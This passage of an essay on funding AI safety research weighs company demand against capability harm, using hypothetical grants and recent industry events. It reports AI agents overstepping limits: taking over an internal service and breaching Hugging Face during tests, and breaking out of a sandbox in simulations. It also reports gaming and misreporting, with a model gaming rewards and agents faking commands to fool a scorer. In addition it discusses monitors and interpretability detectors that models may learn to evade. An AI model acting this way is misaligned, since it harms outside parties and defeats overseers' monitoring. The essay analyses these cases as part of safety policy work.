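So far this fits the thermostat model, but some of the effort came before the accidents. In early April, Anthropic had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers had left model training to work on safeguards and security. Its reasons included the growing use of agents inside the company and the fear that attackers would target a model as capable as Mythos. OpenAI also attributed its slowdown partly to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. So a company can increase its safety effort because it expects trouble, even if nobody outside has seen any.

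Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report that in late July, after the attack, OpenAI broke up its team for assessing catastrophic risks and gave senior staff elsewhere responsibility for particular risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the report is right, the attack led OpenAI to spend more on containing its agents, but the company still disbanded the team that looked at other dangers.

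### Where the freed resources would have gone

Anthropic's reassignment is unusually direct evidence about what a company does with people it no longer needs for safety. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If outside help had let them finish a month sooner, product engineers would presumably have returned to products, and researchers to training models, a month sooner too. This supports the writer's view of where savings go. However, much of the work involved changing Anthropic's own computer systems, which an academic with a grant could hardly have done.

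The writer's reassurance about small budgets is weaker for monitoring. Suppose a company has to monitor $500 million of computing power a year, and the monitoring overhead is 20%, or $100 million. An outside method that reduced the overhead to 5% would save that company $75 million a year, more than twice the earlier estimate of $30 million for the whole industry. If the company has fixed in advance which runs to monitor, as OpenAI now largely has, it is in the first row of the table and may spend the savings on more training.

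The same method would probably have had a different effect in June. OpenAI already had monitors, but it ran them mainly on the work it considered riskiest and not on the tests that led to the attack. A much cheaper monitor might have led OpenAI to cover those tests. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI says it chose what to monitor according to risk, so cost may not have been the obstacle, in which case even a free monitor would not have changed the outcome.

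Shortening a pause in a training run can free far more resources than a company spends on safety. OpenAI said it was holding back its largest run while it gathered evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. If an outside method supplied that evidence two weeks early, the company could use its computers for the run two weeks sooner. This resembles Critch's case of a company that waits for a fixed level of reliability. Funders who worry about racing should worry more about research that ends a pause than about research that saves a company a few salaries.

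Outside research can also use up a company's resources. If an academic shows that a monitor misses one attack in ten, the company has to assign engineers to fix it, some of whom may come from product teams. The writer makes the related point that AI companies will probably respond to political advocacy by spending more on lobbying, which at least costs them money. In the model of a grant, R could then be positive, because outsiders have tied up money and staff that might otherwise have gone into racing.

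### Is it better to let small failures happen?

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest example for the warning-sign argument. If an outside researcher had convinced OpenAI in June to monitor its cybersecurity tests, security staff would probably have stopped the agents. Hugging Face would then have had nothing to disclose, and Anthropic might not have searched its own records until much later. OpenAI might still have slowed down because of its worries about Astra, but probably with less urgency.

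The argument is much weaker as a reason to tolerate small failures, because OpenAI's small failures changed little. Agents were leaving one another messages in May and had taken over an internal service by early July, yet OpenAI resumed testing. The change came after the failure had harmed another company and become public. A funder who holds back a safeguard in the hope of useful warnings is therefore relying on accidents large enough to hurt outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

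Anthropic responded to small signs that only its own staff had seen. In February it undid three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and its checks flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. A small failure seems much more likely to lead to action when somebody is looking for it and can stop the work. Funders can support research that makes failures easier to detect, so that there are warnings without more harm.

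Researchers can also produce warnings on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations that put no real data at risk, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. But a demonstration may be less persuasive than an accident. Anthropic says its earlier safety documents had already described the two faults it suspects caused its own incidents, yet the incidents still happened.

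Waiting for warnings also becomes riskier if AI systems get better at hiding their misbehaviour. Cotra reports that in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the same trick could mislead people. She is unsure whether there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. She thinks work on detecting hidden misbehaviour deserves funding even if it also prevents some visible accidents.

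A single grant probably has little effect on warnings. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a major public accident before AI becomes able to take over, and the grant lowers it to 59%. If such an accident would raise the chance of an effective treaty by five percentage points, the grant lowers the chance of a treaty by 0.05 points. A funder would have to weigh that against a one-point reduction in the chance of an accident that might do serious damage or get out of control.

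The writer's recommendation doesn't require anyone to let an accident happen. Funders can pay advocates to have plans ready for the next accident, as well-funded campaigners for pandemic preparedness might have done before Covid-19. Advocates can also make more use of accidents that have already happened. A friend of the writer who works on AI policy in Germany says that politicians are often rather shocked when he explains the Hugging Face attack to them in detail.

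## How could a funder judge the two questions separately?

The model of a grant has five inputs: the safety gain (s), the capability harm (c), the displacement share of each (ds and dc), and the value of what companies do with freed resources (R). A funder can only guess at these numbers, but can base each guess on separate evidence, much of it public.

### Where the estimates come from

A reviewer can estimate s and c without knowing whether any company wants the research. Not knowing may improve the estimates, since commercial interest can make a project look more useful or more dangerous than it is. One reviewer could read the proposal with the commercial parts removed while another estimates the displacement shares.

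The most useful evidence for s is a likely adopter, so the applicant should be able to name who would use the result and which failure it would help them prevent. Sales are some evidence too. *AI safety needs startups*, a forum post in favour of commercial work, calls revenue "a reality check" on whether anyone wants a product. Revenue is better evidence when the failure would hurt the buyer. A bank will pay to stop an agent from leaking its accounts, but its spending is little evidence of protection from a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

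To judge c, the researchers can apply Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 test to their method. The funder should also ask whether the result would let companies sell something they can't sell now, or remove a doubt that has kept them from investing. How the researchers publish also matters. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, advised safety organisations to estimate the balance of safety and capabilities in each output, consult trusted outsiders, and then choose whom to share it with.

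For ds, job adverts are often the earliest public sign, because companies hire before they publish. An advert for engineers to build a specific kind of monitor is much stronger evidence than one for "safety researchers". Papers show what a company can already do, but they appear late and leave out private work. The funder can also look at how soon rivals are likely to finish. In September 2026, Metinko (2026), in *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*, reported new funding for a company that monitors AI agents. A month later, The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A* (2026) covered a rival that said its revenue had grown eightfold since January. An applicant who sought a grant that autumn to build a general-purpose agent monitor would have needed strong reasons for calling the field neglected.

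These signs bear on the four factors discussed above: whether a company will do the work at all, in time, well enough and in public. Quality is the hardest to judge from outside, though this may get easier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that four outside organisations would examine parts of its safety work. One of them, Transluce, is studying the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. But access is limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

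Estimating dc means asking the same questions about the capability gain alone. For example, a reader of Hobbhahn's 2026 post *The case for AGI safety products* asked whether the capabilities team of a company that cared only about money could build agent monitors, which Apollo now sells. Hobbhahn replied that monitors might make consumer products more capable but were unlikely to advance the most powerful models, because hundreds of people already work on that full-time. The reader answered that those people aren't all working on monitors. To settle this, a funder would need to know how many of them work on keeping agents reliable over long tasks, the capability a monitor might improve.

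R depends on whether the likely adopters already have people doing the work, since only those people can move to something else.

A funder can also ask companies whether they plan to fund the work themselves. It should discount their answers somewhat, because a company that denies having plans may get the work for free.

### Three invented grants

The grants below are hypothetical, with numbers chosen to show how the estimates combine. Suppose they all cost the same, and the best alternative use of the money is worth 2.

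| | Jailbreak defence | Honesty test | Theory of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain (s) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Capability harm (c) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Displacement share of the gain (ds) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Displacement share of the harm (dc) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Freed resources (R) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net value** | **0.2** | **6.4** | **−1.8** |
| Commercial-demand rule | Reject | May reject | Accept |

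The jailbreak defence is a filter for disguised harmful requests, much like those companies already use. There is plenty of evidence that its displacement share is high. In an August press release, the security company Alice (2026) said that it works with eight of the ten leading AI labs and helps Anthropic, Google and Cohere harden models against such attacks before release. This is a seller's account of its own business, but at least some of those labs are probably paying. The surviving gain is 1, the surviving harm is 0.3, and companies do 0.5 of damage with the engineers they no longer need for this work.

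The funder is right to follow the rule and reject this grant, but only because the money would do more elsewhere. If ds were 0.72 or lower, with the other estimates unchanged, the grant would be worth at least 2. ds could be that low if the filter also worked on models that anyone can download, whose users often have no security team. If ds were just above 0.92 instead of 0.9, the grant would be slightly harmful, but the funder would still reject it.

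Companies would gladly run the honesty test on their models, but none would pay for it, because rivals could use it for free and the results might be embarrassing, so ds is only 0.2. Companies could also use the test to tune their models, which might make them more accurate and easier to sell. But companies already work hard on accuracy, so much of that harm would happen anyway, and dc is 0.6.

A reviewer who asks whether companies would pay for the test will approve the best grant of the three, while one who asks whether companies are interested will reject it. The decision is most sensitive to ds, because the grant's value falls below 2 once ds passes 0.64. That could happen if a company were about to publish an equally good test of its own. Changing dc alone would not reverse the decision, since the grant is worth 4 even if companies would have caused none of the harm without it. For the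 value to fall to 2, the harm would have to grow by half, to 6, and all of it would have to be due to the grant, which could happen if the test prompted companies to invest in new capability research.

The theory project, the earlier example of basic research on how networks learn, might help safety researchers predict dangerous skills as well as helping developers. It passes the rule because no company would pay for it, but its surviving harm of 5.4 exceeds its surviving gain of 3.6.

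This verdict is the least certain, because it depends almost entirely on c, which the researchers can't measure in advance. The grant becomes positive if c is below 4 and beats the alternative if c is below about 1.8. The estimate of 6 might be an average of a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of a harm of 60, in which case the grant would probably do some good, with a small chance of doing a great deal of damage. Past projects wouldn't help much in estimating c, since ten such projects would all turn out harmless about 35% of the time. The funder could ask the researchers to show their results to safety teams before publishing. If this halved c without reducing s, the grant would be worth 0.9, which is better than nothing but still below the alternative.

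### The case for selling safety research

Some founders and investors argue that if companies will pay for safety research, safety researchers should sell it to them, because customers and investors have far more money than foundations. Apart, a safety research organisation, makes this case in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, which compares $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A commenter pointed out that much of the $67 billion already pays for reliability, monitoring, security and similar work. The author agreed, and said the main point was that the safety field makes too little use of commercial markets.

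The fullest argument is Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products*. By AGI he means AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take an expert six months. He thinks some products, including monitors, automated tests and interpretability tools, can make such systems meaningfully safer and also earn a profit. This requires customers' demands to roughly align with the need to prevent extreme risks. He says that building such products would be an "actively bad idea" if the two don't align.

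He expects enough overlap for two reasons. He thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of today's systems, so methods that work now should partly carry over. He also argues that some ordinary problems have the same solutions as extreme ones. For instance, limits on what an employee's account can reach also limit a misaligned model that uses the account. A company can improve its methods on common failures, where it has plenty of data, and apply them to rare and dangerous ones. He acknowledges that anyone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory should reject the argument.

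Funding matters to him because he expects automated safety research to need a lot of computing power. He thought an organisation might be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide such sums faster than foundations. He says companies spend 5–10% as much on IT security as on IT, and considers a similar share plausible for AI safety, though it could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy. Eric Ho, who now runs the interpretability company Goodfire, made a similar guess in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*.

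Hobbhahn also replies to the redundancy objection, which is that if safety products are profitable, people who only want profit will eventually build them, so no one else needs to. He answers that the market wouldn't appear by itself for years, and that the people who understand extreme risks mostly work at non-profits and leading AI companies. In the model's terms, he claims that ds is low because others would come too late and do the work less well.

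The funding for Raindrop and Rein Security is evidence against the claim about timing, at least for ordinary agent monitoring, because investors backed several companies within a year of his post. It doesn't refute the claim about quality. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's database may miss an agent that is hiding its intentions, and few customers have encountered that kind of agent.

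Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, now runs a fund for AI safety companies. He writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety makes people trust a technology, as it did with air travel, and that this trust helps the technology spread. Critch would count the faster spread as a harm. Ralston concedes that markets alone are unlikely to solve some of the most serious dangers, including threats to human existence from misaligned AI, and wants public money spent on those.

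### Two companies that tried it

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, started with philanthropic money. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. Investors offered more than it wanted to raise in its first round. Apollo set up a separate team to build products, starting with monitors for AI coding agents, and reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Philanthropists still fund some of its research and its governance work.

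Ten months later, Apollo was still working on catastrophic risks, as another of the outside organisations that OpenAI invited in. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), six people will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. This suggests that selling products hadn't pulled Apollo's research away from its purpose, though ten months is a short time. Apollo might have got the work without becoming a company, since OpenAI also invited METR and Transluce, which are non-profits.

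Goodfire has grown much faster. In February 2026, it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The $150 million is nearly four times what Open Philanthropy set aside for all 21 areas of its 2025 call. A funder considering a grant for general interpretability tools should now assume a higher ds than in 2024.

Goodfire's customers have also influenced what it does. Its platform is mainly for designing and training models and for scientific discovery. It reports halving the rate at which a language model makes things up, and finding signs of Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model. Both seem valuable, but neither is mainly about preventing an AI catastrophe.

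The training work may even make one safety check less reliable. The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the worry that an interpretability tool eventually stops working if developers train a model to satisfy it. A model punished when a detector finds "bad thoughts" may learn to have the same thoughts where the detector can't find them. Goodfire says it is aware of the risk and managing it. One commenter thought its method might be different because it breaks each training adjustment into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply. Another replied that the pressure would move to the parts nobody understands. Nobody in the discussion had data, so a foundation could usefully pay an independent group to test this. Goodfire's competitors have no obvious reason to pay for the test, and it would be awkward for Goodfire to be the only judge of its own method.

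In November, Goodfire agreed to send researchers into OpenAI to examine models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company. A foundation's grant is unlikely to decide whether Goodfire's commercial work goes ahead when an AI developer has considered paying $5 billion or more for the company.

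### When customers steer the research

The main objection to for-profit safety research, which Hobbhahn raises himself, is that paying customers will shift the work away from catastrophic risks. A company might start by selling safety tests to AI labs, then find that the labs pay more for capability tests and for tasks to train models on. A company that builds safety monitors might discover that it can earn more by using them to analyse a model's capabilities. Or the labs might be too small a market, so the company ends up building whatever ordinary businesses want. Hobbhahn worries that at each step somebody will have a plausible argument that the profitable choice is also good for safety in the long run.

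A reader replied that start-ups often succeed by changing direction, so a company that sells something only loosely related to safety can return a year later with more money and staff and build what it originally wanted. That is possible, but by then its investors and customers would expect more of the first product. Non-profit status isn't reliable protection either. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and went on to become one of the biggest contributors to the race for AGI.

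A funder can include this drift in ds. Suppose an investor would certainly back a company to build the honesty test, but customers would divert half the company's effort to something else. That would make ds 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the grant would be worth 3.4, which still beats the alternative. An investor's interest shows that a company will do something in the area, but the funder has to judge how much of the original plan the company would carry out.

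Hobbhahn suggests that a funder pay for six months of exploration, after which the money becomes either a donation or a share in a new company, depending on whether the research suits a business. This costs more than guessing, but it produces evidence about commercial demand, and the funder keeps part of the value if demand is strong.

### In defence of the simple rule

A grantmaker with 200 proposals might reasonably find this excessive. Asking whether a company would pay for the research takes perhaps ten minutes per proposal, or about a week in total. Making the five estimates would take 400 working days if each proposal needed two days.

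The extra work may not even lead to better decisions, because the estimates are rough and the applicant supplies much of the evidence. Applicants tend to believe that their project is unique, and they know that saying so helps. If the applicant for the jailbreak defence persuaded the funder that both shares were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the estimated value would rise from 0.2 to 4.4. A funder who picks the proposals with the highest estimates will pick many whose estimates are too high. Out of 20 redundant proposals, each with a one-in-ten chance of such a mistake, two on average would look excellent. Applicants would find it harder to sway a funder who asks only whether companies already buy this kind of thing.

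These are good reasons to use the rule as a crude test of redundancy, but not as a test of harm, because its mistakes about harm are systematic. Funders who follow it will keep approving projects like the theory of learning, and nobody will notice, because no company's interest will prompt anyone to ask about harm. It would help to spend another ten minutes asking whether somebody could use the research to train a more capable model if it worked as well as the applicant hopes.

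The funder could then save the full procedure for large grants and for proposals on which the two quick answers conflict. Even there, rough ranges may be enough. If the funder thinks ds for the honesty test is between 0.1 and 0.6, the grant is worth between 7.4 and 2.4, so it beats the alternative across the whole range and the exact figure doesn't matter. If ds for the jailbreak defence is between 0.8 and 0.95, the grant is worth at most 1.2, and the funder can reject it without further work. For the theory project, the plausible range of c is so wide that more work on the estimate probably won't settle it.

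Funders could also test their guesses by recording ds for every proposal, including those they reject, and checking two years later whether a company had done the work, how well, and whether it published. Rejected proposals that found no other money are the most informative, because they show what happened without a grant. If companies had done only three in ten of the projects that reviewers called redundant, the funder would have reason to trust the simple rule less.
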